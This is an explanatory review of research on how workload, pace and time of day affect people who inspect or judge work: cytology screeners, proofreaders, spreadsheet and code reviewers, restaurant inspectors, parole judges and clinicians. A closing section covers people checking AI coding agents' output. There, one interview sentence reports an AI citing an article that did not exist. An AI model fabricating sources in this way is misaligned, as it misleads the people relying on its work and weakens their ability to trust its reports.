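In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (2010), Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked three cytotechnologists in Indianapolis to work progressively faster with the ThinPrep system. The cytotechnologists examined 9,667 slides over eight weeks. They kept to their usual pace for three weeks, worked as fast as they felt was safe for another three, and then aimed for about 15% more. Colleagues re-examined every slide. Levi and colleagues repeated the design with three screeners and the FocalPoint system.

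The table compares the first and last phases. The second row applies the FDA's counting method to the published figures.

| | ThinPrep, usual pace | ThinPrep, fastest | FocalPoint, usual pace | FocalPoint, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides examined per day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Counted slides per day | 66 | 83 | 67 | 79 |
| Slides examined in full | 25% | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |

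Both groups reported fewer abnormal slides as they sped up, although their counted workload stayed below 100 slides a day. The regulation lowers the limit proportionally for shorter days. The ThinPrep screeners screened for 6.7 hours a day in the last phase, which allowed them 84 counted slides, and their average was just within that limit.

Longer hours can't explain the fall, because the ThinPrep screeners already screened for 7.3 hours a day at their usual pace, and in the last phase they ran out of slides before the end of the shift. Their time per slide dropped from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes, so the study is evidence about time pressure, not about a vigilance decrement.

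The size of the fall in the ThinPrep study is uncertain because the published counts are inconsistent. The three screeners' separate results for the last phase add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107 (8.6%), while the combined results list 300, which would be 9.7%. A fall from 10.4% to 8.6% is unlikely to be due to chance, but a fall to 9.7% could well be.

The re-examination found 11 missed abnormal slides in the first phase and 21 in the last. The published miss rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Elsheikh and colleagues then tripled both counts, because a second look finds only about 30% of misses, and reported a significant difference. Tripling may better estimate how many slides the screeners missed, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for an increase.

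The screeners seem to have adopted a stricter criterion. In interviews afterwards, they described ignoring subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Test results for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers, fit this description. Among slides with mildly abnormal cells of uncertain significance, the share with HPV rose from 48% to 59%. Elsheikh and colleagues take this as a sign that the screeners were under-reporting abnormalities.

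The published counts suggest the harm may have been limited. Uncertain slides with HPV stayed at about 3% of all slides examined, while those without it fell from 3.5% to 2.4%. Most of the slides that screeners stopped reporting as uncertain therefore carried little risk of cancer. The screeners found 24 high-grade abnormalities, the most serious precancerous changes, in each phase, but these numbers are too small to show whether they were missing more of them.

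The fast pace was also unpleasant. Two of the screeners used timers to keep up. They occasionally could not tell whether yeast they had noticed was on the current slide or one from two slides earlier. All three needed frequent rests and believed they could not work this way routinely. They also knew that colleagues would check everything, which may have made them less careful than usual.

Evidence about the time of day is less consistent. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Does the time of day or weekday affect screening accuracy?*, compared the morning and afternoon results of four screeners. Two reported fewer abnormal slides in the afternoon, when they also worked faster. A third reported fewer uncertain slides but more low-grade abnormalities in the morning. The researchers found no overall pattern, so they recommend tracking each screener separately.

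### Lower recommended limits

In 2011, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 counted slides a day when using these systems. It also recommended that they screen for at most seven hours in an eight-hour shift, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch, all away from the microscope. At least 15% of slides should get a full examination, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal slides if that is higher. This minimum reduces the incentive in the FDA's counting method.

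The figure of 70 has more evidence behind it than 100, but not much. The two studies in which screeners sped up had only six participants in total, and Elsheikh, who chaired the task force, worked on both. In both studies, the usual pace was slightly under 70 counted slides. The studies show that results got worse above roughly that level, but they don't show that 70 is safe, because nobody tested whether the same people would have found more at 50.

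Birdsong (2012), speaking for a group of professional societies, asked federal advisers to reassess workload standards by their effect on sensitivity. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, argued that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that a lower limit alone would not be enough. The federal maximum is still 100 slides a day.

The FDA (2016) did not require a workload study for an updated ThinPrep system because it considered the changes minor. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* describes a newer system that uses AI to analyse all the cells on a slide and shows the screener a gallery of the relevant ones. A limit based on the time needed to search a whole slide may not suit someone who mainly judges selected cells.

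Moriarty believes that workload limits helped improve smear reading after 1988, which is plausible given the earlier quotas of more than 200 slides. But she argues that regulators should first decide what share of abnormal slides screeners must find, then set a workload that lets them find it. The limit of 100 slides in no less than eight hours caps both volume and pace, but nobody derived it this way. A laboratory can avoid the worst abuses by obeying the limit and still not know how many abnormal slides its screeners miss.

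## Proofreading, spreadsheets and code review

Proofreaders often can't recognise an error by how it looks, as a cytotechnologist recognises an abnormal cell. For example, "Payment is due in 30 days" reads well even if the parties agreed on 60. People who check spreadsheets or review code have the same difficulty. They must understand the material to judge it, and the error may be a mismatch between two places that each look fine.

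Understanding a text can also make its errors harder to notice. Readers use context to predict the next word, so they need less information from the page to recognise it. In the experiments reported in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, people detected errors more reliably in words that were hard to predict than in predictable ones.

Unlike the watchers in Mackworth's test, proofreaders also set their own pace, and can slow down, reread a paragraph or skip one. A proofreader who is getting tired might find as many errors as before but take longer, or keep up the same speed and miss more. A test of how time on task affects proofreading therefore has to record both how fast people read and how many errors they find.

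### Which errors proofreaders find

Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 people passages of about 350 words, each with 24 errors. They had seven minutes for each passage, enough to read it several times. Bold italics marked the errors in half of the passages. The last column of the table is calculated from the published differences between marked and unmarked passages.

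| Type of error | Example | Corrected when unmarked | Corrected when marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "graeter" for "greater" | 76% | 92% |
| Grammar | "can produces" | 63% | 82% |
| Meaning | "moon" for "sun" | 39% | 76% |

The spelling errors formed non-words. The grammar errors included faulty punctuation and capital letters, so 63% is only a rough figure for correctly spelled wrong words. People corrected almost twice as many errors of meaning once they knew where to look, which suggests that the main difficulty was noticing them. A spelling checker removes the errors that people in this experiment found most easily, but not the kind they found least often.

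Shafto cites earlier studies in which noise made people miss more errors that depend on context, but not more misspellings. Higher physiological arousal helped people find contextual errors. If fatigue acts like noise, a tired proofreader would still catch misspellings but miss more contextual errors. A supervisor who counted corrections might not notice. This is only a prediction, because Shafto did not test tired people.

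Misspellings can be harder to find than other errors. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, which used naturally occurring errors, people detected 71% of the errors in sentence structure but only 33% of the spelling errors. The errors also differed in their position in the sentence and the text, so this was not a controlled comparison of error types.

Participants in that study found an average of 54 of roughly 100 errors, but individual totals varied widely, from 1 to 92. They wrongly underlined an average of 12 words in about 1,500. As in many vigilance experiments, false alarms were so rare that it is hard to separate sensitivity from criterion.

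### Reading one's own text

Evidence conflicts on whether familiarity with a text helps people proofread it. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability* reviews some experiments in which reading a passage beforehand made people faster and more accurate at proofreading it, and another in which it made them miss more errors. The materials may explain the conflict, because the experiment in which people missed more errors had them read whole essays first but tested them on separate sentences.

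Writing a text seems to affect proofreading differently from reading it. In one experiment, people spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life and proofread it 20 minutes later. They found fewer errors, such as "student like" for "student life", in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by other people. In other studies, typing out a passage helped people notice its misspellings, but composing their own essay from its contents did not. Authors know what they meant to write, so they may predict the words more strongly than other readers do.

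An author who checks a report at the end of a long day may miss errors because they wrote it, because they are tired, or both. Rest would not solve the first problem, but having a colleague check the report would.

### Time on task and rare errors

Few studies directly test how time on task affects proofreading. Shafto's participants proofread for at most 28 minutes, and she compared types of error and age groups, not early and late passages. *Reading and skimming from computer screens and books* describes a 1982 experiment by Muter and colleagues in which people read for two hours. They read 28.5% more slowly from a screen than from a book and understood the text equally well. But the experiment compared screens with books and measured comprehension, so it can't show whether people miss more errors in the second hour.

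Tests of how error prevalence affects proofreading are just as hard to find. Shafto's passages had about one error in every 15 words, far more than most documents that reach a proofreader. If rarity affects proofreading as it affects searches for tools in simulated baggage, people would miss more than 61% of the errors of meaning in a nearly clean text. The effect might be smaller in proofreading, because someone who reads every word can't give up the search early in the same way, or larger, because long stretches of correct text encourage reading for content.

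Proofreaders may not notice when they are missing errors. In *Metacognition and proofreading* (2019), younger and older adults were both overconfident about their performance. Such overconfidence weakens any rule that lets proofreaders work until they feel their accuracy slipping.

### Errors in spreadsheets

Few cells in a typical spreadsheet are wrong, but a large spreadsheet very probably contains at least one incorrect bottom-line figure, according to Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016). If one formula in 100 is wrong and errors occur independently, a spreadsheet with 300 formulas has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. An inspector would have to find about three wrong formulas among almost 300 correct ones.

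In an experiment published in 1999, Panko asked students to search individually for errors in a spreadsheet, then meet in groups of three to pool their findings and search for more. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports that groups found about a third more errors than individuals. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) puts the usual detection rate at 50% to 60% for individuals and up to 80% for teams.

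If three people each found 60% of the errors, and their misses were independent, together they would find 94%. The students evidently tended to miss the same errors, as the aircraft inspectors did. The extra errors that groups found were mostly ones that individuals had particular trouble finding, which makes the gain more valuable than its size suggests. But the meeting also gave everyone a second look at the spreadsheet, so extra time may explain part of the gain.

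Students found omissions much less often than typing mistakes or faulty formulas, according to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008). If a budget leaves out pension contributions, for example, no cell looks wrong, so checking every cell carefully may not reveal the omission. The inspector has to work out what the budget should contain and compare that with what is there.

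Detection rates in program code can be lower still. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono in which individuals found 23% of the seeded errors, teams of three found 44% on average, and the best team found 63%.

Panko's experiments on confidence concerned people who build spreadsheets, not people who inspect them. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), Panko reports that an attempt to make developers less confident had modest success in reducing both overconfidence and errors. According to *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), Panko did this by showing participants evidence that other developers had been overconfident. Inspectors may overestimate themselves too, as proofreaders do, but these experiments did not measure that.

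### Lines per hour and length of session

Programmers have much more specific advice about how fast and how long to review. Much of it goes back to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s. He had worked in hardware manufacturing, where a mistake in silicon meant scrapping the part, so he wanted to find software errors early too. In his method, the members of a small team study the code separately, then meet to go through it and record the errors.

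Fagan's *Design and Code Inspections* (1976) reports that inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code reviewed in less formal walk-throughs. This is evidence for the method as a whole, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from working slowly, since the inspections also differed from walk-throughs in preparation, roles and record-keeping.

Fagan's article gives a pace of about 150 lines an hour for a code inspection meeting and recommends sessions of no more than two hours, because teams seemed to become less efficient at finding errors after that and to recover after doing something else. This sounds like a vigilance decrement, but it was an impression from practice, not a controlled comparison. In *Inspections in Application Development* (1977), IBM told each installation to adapt the time estimates to its own circumstances.

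The claim that faster inspection finds fewer errors has better support. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, used data from several hundred code inspections and from later testing, which exposes some of the errors that inspectors missed. Its model relates the effort spent per thousand lines of code to how effective the inspection is, and Bell Labs used it to set recommended rates. But inspection speeds were not assigned at random, so differences between projects or teams may account for some of the relationship.

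In 2006 SmartBear, a company that sells review software, published another widely repeated set of numbers, from a study of code review at Cisco. It recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time, at less than about 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. Reviewing 400 lines would take 48 minutes at 500 lines an hour, and two hours and 40 minutes at Fagan's pace. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Fagan's applies to a team meeting and SmartBear's to a person reading alone.

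The Cisco study measured how many defects reviewers reported per thousand lines of code. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the hit rate is unknown. A fast review that reported few defects may have been careless, or the code may have been simple and mostly correct. The 60-to-90-minute limit has even less support, because it appears to rest on a general belief about concentration rather than a comparison of short and long sessions. SmartBear had a commercial interest in the subject, although that alone doesn't make the numbers wrong.

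The evidence therefore supports giving reviewers enough time per line, but it doesn't establish a particular number of lines. The limits on session length are reasonable rules of thumb that have not yet been properly tested.

### Files shown later in a review

Most code review today is less formal than Fagan's inspections. A programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and colleagues read it on screen when they have time. GitHub and similar tools list the changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top.

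In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files listed later received fewer comments. The pattern remained when they controlled for the number of changed lines and for whether a file contained tests, because test files often come last and attract few comments. However, reviewers sometimes comment on a repeated problem only once, so fewer comments don't necessarily mean less attention.

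Fregnan and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 106 people reviewed five short files with two planted defects. In the "corner case" defect, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a discount, but the code left out level 2. In the other, a missing "break" instruction made the program charge the wrong shipping cost. One defect was in the first file and the other in the last, in random order.

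| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the corner-case defect were 64% lower when it was in the last file, which means the chance of finding it was about 41% lower. For the missing "break", the difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a drop of the same size.

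They suggest that the corner case requires more mental effort because the reviewer has to compare the code with its documentation. A reviewer can recognise a missing "break" as a familiar pattern without fully understanding the program. This resembles the difference between errors of meaning and misspellings in Shafto's experiment. Their explanation is only a possible one, since the difference between the two effects in the table could easily be due to chance.

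After seeing the defects, most participants rejected the idea that position had affected them (73% for the corner case and 76% for the missing "break").

### Why position is not fatigue

A file's place in a list is a poor measure of how tired the reviewer is. The experiment had only five files, all short, while a reviewer at work may open the first file of a pull request at the end of an exhausting day. Fregnan and colleagues mention declining attention and overloaded working memory as possible causes, but they did not test either.

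Reviewers may also have spent less effort on the last file. It was visible on their screens for an average of 6.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the first. Some of the extra time on the first file may have gone into understanding the purpose of the change, and some reviewers may have hurried to finish. Satisfaction of search is a less likely explanation, because reviewers who had found one defect were about as likely to find the other as those who had not.

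To help separate these causes, researchers could compare reviewers who take a break before the last file with those who continue. The break should improve detection if time on task is responsible, but make little difference if reviewers regard the last file as less important. Researchers could also compare performance on the same short review at the start and end of a working day.

Reviewers don't always follow the list either. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, cite a study by Bouraffa and colleagues of more than 23,000 pull requests, in which comments departed from alphabetical order in 44.6%. In their own survey of 1,355 developers, 58% said that alphabetical order increases context switching and contributes to fatigue, and 64% worried that it might make them miss bugs. The survey results are opinions, and participants in Fregnan's experiment were mostly unaware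 of how position affected their own work.

The effect looks much smaller in the history of real projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests and assumed that a review had missed a bug if the next change to the same file was a bug fix. By this measure, reviewers had missed bugs in 56.7% of files at the top of the list and 61.5% of files in 30th place. File position differed by only 0.044 standard deviations between files with and without a later bug fix.

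Even this small difference is hard to interpret, because only very large pull requests have a 30th file and the comparison partly reflects their size. The measure of missed bugs is also crude, since a later fix may address a problem that did not exist at the time of the review. The data neither confirm nor rule out the large effect in Fregnan's experiment.

The number of files had a clearer effect on comments. Each additional file reduced the odds that a given file would receive a comment by 8.7%, so going from five files to 15 would cut those odds by about 60%. Reviewers may have grown tired, but they may also have had a fixed amount of time to divide among more files. Comments are also an unreliable sign of a thorough check. Files with a later bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, perhaps because reviewers recognised them as risky but did not find every problem.

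### Memory, gaze and mental load

Working memory may matter most when an error involves several parts of a program. Fregnan and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers with greater working memory capacity found more of these defects, but capacity was only weakly related to finding other kinds. Showing related files together might therefore help even a rested reviewer, who would have less to remember.

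Recent experiments have tried to measure or reduce reviewers' mental load with eye tracking. In *GazePrinter* (2026), novices trying to understand unfamiliar code could see where experts had looked. On one task, they finished in 859 seconds on average, compared with 979 for those without this help, and reported a lower mental load. They also scored slightly lower, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The task was to understand code, not to find defects, so showing where an expert has looked could still help in code review.

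*An Eye for Trust* (2026) studies code review under urgency, using code from authors whose reputations differ. It measures mental load by how often and how long reviewers look at the bug report, the changed code and the tests. These measures show where a reviewer's effort goes, but a long look may reflect either careful checking or confusion. As with chest X-rays, a long look also doesn't guarantee that the reviewer recognises the defect.

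## Judgements made late in the working day

Restaurant inspectors, parole judges and doctors spend the day making considered judgements on separate cases, and researchers have often found that they decide differently as the day goes on. Many attribute this to decision fatigue, the idea that repeated decisions wear people down until they choose whatever is easiest. But the late cases may also differ from the early ones, just as the last file in a code review may differ from the first. Unless the cases come in random or nearly random order, the change in decisions may be due to the cases rather than the person deciding them.

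### Restaurant inspections

In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel studied health inspections of restaurants and other food businesses. Their earlier draft, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), describes the data, which cover 12,017 visits by 86 inspectors to 3,399 establishments in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. A visit took about an hour. Inspectors cited an average of 2.4 violations per visit, including 0.9 critical violations, which contribute more directly to illness or injury.

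Inspectors cited fewer violations as the day went on. In the draft, citations fell by 3.15% with each further inspection. The published version uses hours instead of inspections. Ibanez and Toffel report in *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* that citations fell by 3.73% for each hour already spent inspecting that day. At that rate, an inspector who had spent four hours on inspections would cite about 14% fewer violations, or roughly one fewer violation every three visits.

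Citations also fell by 5.0% when a visit was likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time. These visits were 4.3% shorter, but citations per hour did not reliably change. The inspectors were probably hurrying to get home, which is time pressure rather than fatigue. Hurrying does not fully explain the decline over the day, because visits later in the day were shorter and also produced fewer citations per hour.

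The evidence is weaker for critical violations, which matter most. Critical citations fell by 2.9% for each hour already worked, but this was not significant at the 5% level. A likely late finish reduced non-critical citations by 6.3%. It had no reliable effect on critical ones, although the data can't rule out a fall of up to 9%.

Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same restaurant on different occasions, to separate the inspectors' behaviour from differences between restaurants. This comparison can't show a decline in citations just because inspectors tend to leave consistently clean restaurants until last. The inspectors also had little freedom to arrange their day, since they had to follow due dates and group nearby restaurants together. Establishments with 2.5 more violations at their previous inspection came only 0.02 places later in the day. Visits likely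 to finish late went to establishments with worse records, which should have led to more citations.

Time of day is harder to rule out, because inspectors who have worked longer are usually also inspecting later. The main analysis controls only for broad periods of the day. When Ibanez and Toffel controlled for each hour separately, the effect of earlier inspections remained, but the effect of a likely late finish was no longer significant. Inspectors told them that kitchens often get dirtier during the day, which would hide part of a decline in citations. Longer breaks did not reliably reduce the decline, which may count against fatigue as the cause, but that estimate is imprecise.

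The data also can't show whether inspectors overlooked violations or saw them and let them pass. A tired inspector might not check the back of a freezer, or might notice a problem there and decide not to argue with the owner. Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors never cite a violation that isn't there, so there are no false alarms from which to calculate d′ and c.

Each additional violation at one restaurant also raised citations at the inspector's next restaurant by 1.7%. This resembles the effect of prevalence on people searching for rare targets, if inspectors who have just seen a dirty kitchen expect to find another. The study's best-known estimate, that inspectors could detect 11% more violations, depends partly on this effect. It assumes that the effects of the daily schedule disappear and the effects of the previous visit double. In the draft, removing the effect of earlier inspections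 would add only 3.1% to citations, and removing the effect of a likely late finish would add another 1.4%.

### Parole hearings

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which made decision fatigue famous, reported a much larger change over the day. The study covered 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on requests from prisoners, most of them for parole. Two food breaks divided the judges' day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and nearly none by the end.

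Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who had made many decisions preferred the easier option of leaving the prisoner in prison. Favourable rulings took longer (7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2) and had longer written verdicts. When the analysis included both the number of cases since the break and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases had a significant effect. This suggests that the effect came from making decisions rather than from time on task, but the two measures were so closely correlated that the data can't separate them well.

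The fall to nearly zero exaggerates what happened to a typical prisoner. Sessions ranged from two cases to 28, so only the unusually long ones contributed to the end of the curve. Danziger and colleagues compared the first three cases of each session with the last three for men who had a rehabilitation plan and no earlier prison term, grouping them by time served. Across these groups, judges granted 52% to 63% of the early requests and 9% to 27% of the late ones. Some groups had fewer than 20 men.

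Almost half of the rulings counted as rejections were postponements, with a new review about a month later on average. A judge who postpones a difficult case shortly before lunch may be tired, but may also want more time for it.

### Was the order of cases random?

Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell, thought the result was too neat to be plausible. According to Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), he suspected that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers noticing. Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

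Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, examined 227 decisions from 12 more hearing days and interviewed lawyers, a judge and others involved. They objected that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, tended to come last in a session. Suppose a judge grants 50% of requests from prisoners with lawyers and 20% of the rest. If everyone with a lawyer goes first, the share granted will fall from 50% to 20% during the session, even though the judge applies the same standard throughout.

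Danziger and colleagues had argued from the start that nobody could have arranged the order of cases to produce their result. A case's place depended mostly on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived, and lawyers waited in a room from which they couldn't follow the hearings. Judges decided when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. After the objection, Danziger and colleagues took legal representation into account and still found the decline. But an order that depends on when lawyers arrive isn't the same as a random one, because prisoners without a lawyer must be placed some other way, and better-organised lawyers may both arrive earlier and argue better.

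Glöckner (2023, first published in 2016) used simulations to show that much of the decline in favourable rulings could arise without any mental depletion. The argument depends on favourable rulings taking longer. For example, a judge who plans to stop for lunch in six minutes has time for an average unfavourable ruling but not for an average favourable one. If the judge starts only cases that will fit, the last ruling before lunch will usually be unfavourable. To do this, the judge needs some idea beforehand of how long a case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases, but a judge who has just received the file may be able to guess.

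In the discussion paper *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the original researchers, analyse new data on 804 parole rulings from the same setting. The share of requests granted fell from 60% to around 30% during a session, about half the drop in the original study. After the researchers adjusted for what the judges knew about each prisoner, each later place in the order lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

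Lawyers were again less often present for later cases. Meier and colleagues conclude that this doesn't explain the decline, partly because they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. The other 11 characteristics they checked were not reliably related to case order. They also found little support for several of Glöckner's predictions. Officials told them that the prison service set the order randomly at the time, although traffic could change it by delaying vans or lawyers.

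Meier and colleagues also found that prisoners heard later were more likely to return to prison, by 0.9 percentage points for each place in the order, which gives some reason for doubt. They argue that this happened because the judges released fewer of these prisoners early. For that to be the whole explanation, early release would have to lower the chance of returning by about 64 percentage points among prisoners whose release depended on their place in the order. That is a very large effect for a decision that usually removes the last third of a sentence, when half of the sentences were 14 months or shorter. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points to more than 100, so the true effect may be much smaller. But the same pattern would appear if prisoners heard later were more likely to reoffend for reasons missing from their files.

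### Doctors and nurses

Clinicians' decisions also change during the day. Linder and colleagues (2014), in *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics*, examined 21,867 visits to American primary care practices for acute respiratory infections. The odds of an antibiotic prescription were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a morning or afternoon session than in the first. If doctors prescribed antibiotics to 42% of patients in the first hour, they would prescribe them to about 48% in the fourth. Writing a prescription may be easier than explaining why antibiotics won't help. But patients don't receive appointment times at random, so those seen late in a session may be sicker or more insistent.

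Colonoscopy is closer to inspection, because the doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sanaka and colleagues (2009) found that doctors detected at least one adenoma in 29% of morning patients and 25% of afternoon patients. Gurudu and colleagues (2011) found no reliable difference between morning and afternoon where doctors worked in half-day blocks. Fatigue could explain why the results differ, because a doctor who starts at midday hasn't already worked all morning. Differences between the hospitals could also explain it, such as how well afternoon patients had emptied their bowels.

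Telephone advice lines offer a better test because callers usually reach whichever nurse is free, so a nurse near the end of a shift should receive much the same calls as one who has just started. Allan and colleagues (2019) reported that nurses on a Scottish line made more cautious decisions, such as sending the caller to see someone the same day, the more calls they had taken since their last break. Andersson and colleagues (2025) then tested for decision fatigue in a much larger set of healthcare decisions, with hypotheses specified in advance, and found no evidence for it.

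The 2025 study deserves more weight than the smaller studies that found an effect, because researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can define fatigue by calls, hours or time since a break, and report whichever definition shows an effect. The 2025 result doesn't rule out fatigue in clinical work that differs from advising one caller after another, such as searching a bowel for small growths or reading scans at the end of a 12-hour night shift.

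### Ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues drew on ego depletion, the theory that self-control and decisions use up the same limited mental resource. In the best-known experiment, which Baumeister and colleagues published in 1998, hungry people had to eat radishes and leave a plate of chocolates alone. They then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, compared with 19 for people allowed the chocolates. A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 such tests found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations.

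Much of that average probably came from small studies and journals' tendency to publish positive results. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same depletion experiment with a total of 2,141 people and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. Defenders of the theory objected that the task was a poor way to deplete people. Kathleen Vohs, one of the theory's leading proponents, then organised another test with different tasks in 36 laboratories. The effect among more than 3,500 people was 0.06 standard deviations. At that size, the average depleted person does worse than about 52% of people who were not depleted, compared with 50% if depletion had no effect.

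These failures remove the main theoretical reason to expect a large effect after a few decisions. They are much weaker evidence about a full day's work, because the laboratory tasks took minutes. Meier and colleagues point out that hunger, low mood and general tiredness could also make judges harsher.

Without a reliable theory, it is hard to predict which way fatigue should shift decisions. Researchers have given fatigue as the reason why judges become stricter, restaurant inspectors become more lenient, doctors prescribe more and nurses take fewer risks. In each case, they can argue that the tired person chose the easier option. That may be true, but the argument would be more convincing if they had named the easier option beforehand. Meier and colleagues also cite a study of asylum judges, who hear up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum in the earlier ones.

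Decisions seem to change over the day in some kinds of work, but usually by a modest amount. The best estimate for inspection is about 4% fewer citations with each hour, from the restaurant study, which compares inspections by the same inspector at the same restaurant. The parole study found a far larger change but did less to rule out differences between early and late cases. An employer who sees reviewers pass more items in the afternoon should first check which items reach them then. Assigning items to time slots at random, or reversing the order for half of the batches as in the English mammogram trial, would show how much of the change remains once the mix of items is balanced.

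## People checking the work of AI systems

People check AI systems in three ways. Some judge a finished product, such as a report, an analysis or a change to a program. Others approve each of an AI agent's actions before the agent takes it. Others watch an agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Checking an AI system's finished work is much like proofreading or code review, because the work stays in view and the reviewer sets the pace. Watching an agent as it works is closer to Mackworth's clock test, since a mistake may scroll past in seconds. An approval prompt stays open until the person answers, but it interrupts other work, and the action it describes is nearly always harmless. Performance may therefore decline over time in one of these jobs but not in another. Most of the direct evidence comes from programming, where researchers can plant a defect and see whether anyone fixes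 it.

### Silent defects in finished code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 36 people with at least basic programming skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the check. One silent defect, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's bill. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

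People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

Few of these misses happened because someone didn't check at all. The table shows how far people got.

| Step | Silent-defect tasks, of 71 |
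|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without going through all of these steps. The largest drop-off was between the first two steps. Many people reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In five cases, people had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant, as radiologists can look at a fracture without recognising it.

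People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking would have found more defects. Skill seems to have mattered, since beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no reliable difference.

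Detection improved during the session, from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. This is the opposite of a vigilance decrement, but people saw their results after the third task, and some then suspected traps. Learning could have hidden a modest decline. The silent-defect tasks took between six and ten minutes on average, so the six tasks probably lasted about an hour or less. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which may be far more than a reviewer sees at work. The paper gives no false alarm rate, so readers can't calculate d′ or c from it.

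### When people check less

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. The users checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, when the task bored them or when the AI had done well so far. Some did this deliberately, while others realized it only when something went wrong. One discovered that the AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

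Most of these reasons have little to do with fatigue. Even a rested person has reason to skip the check when they have a deadline and the agent has been right 20 times in a row. Skipping it may be sensible if an error would do too little harm to justify the time needed to find it. But people may judge the risk from weak evidence. One participant in the programming study assumed the code was correct because the tests and the compulsory check had passed.

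A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may have restored people's trust in the agent. That can't fully explain the drop, because participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure's effect had only worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. The 11 tasks also came from only six people, who may have been worse at finding defects.

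### Twice the workload at one company

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to code review when a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

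The number of developers had also grown, so the total volume was 3.1 times as large, while the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

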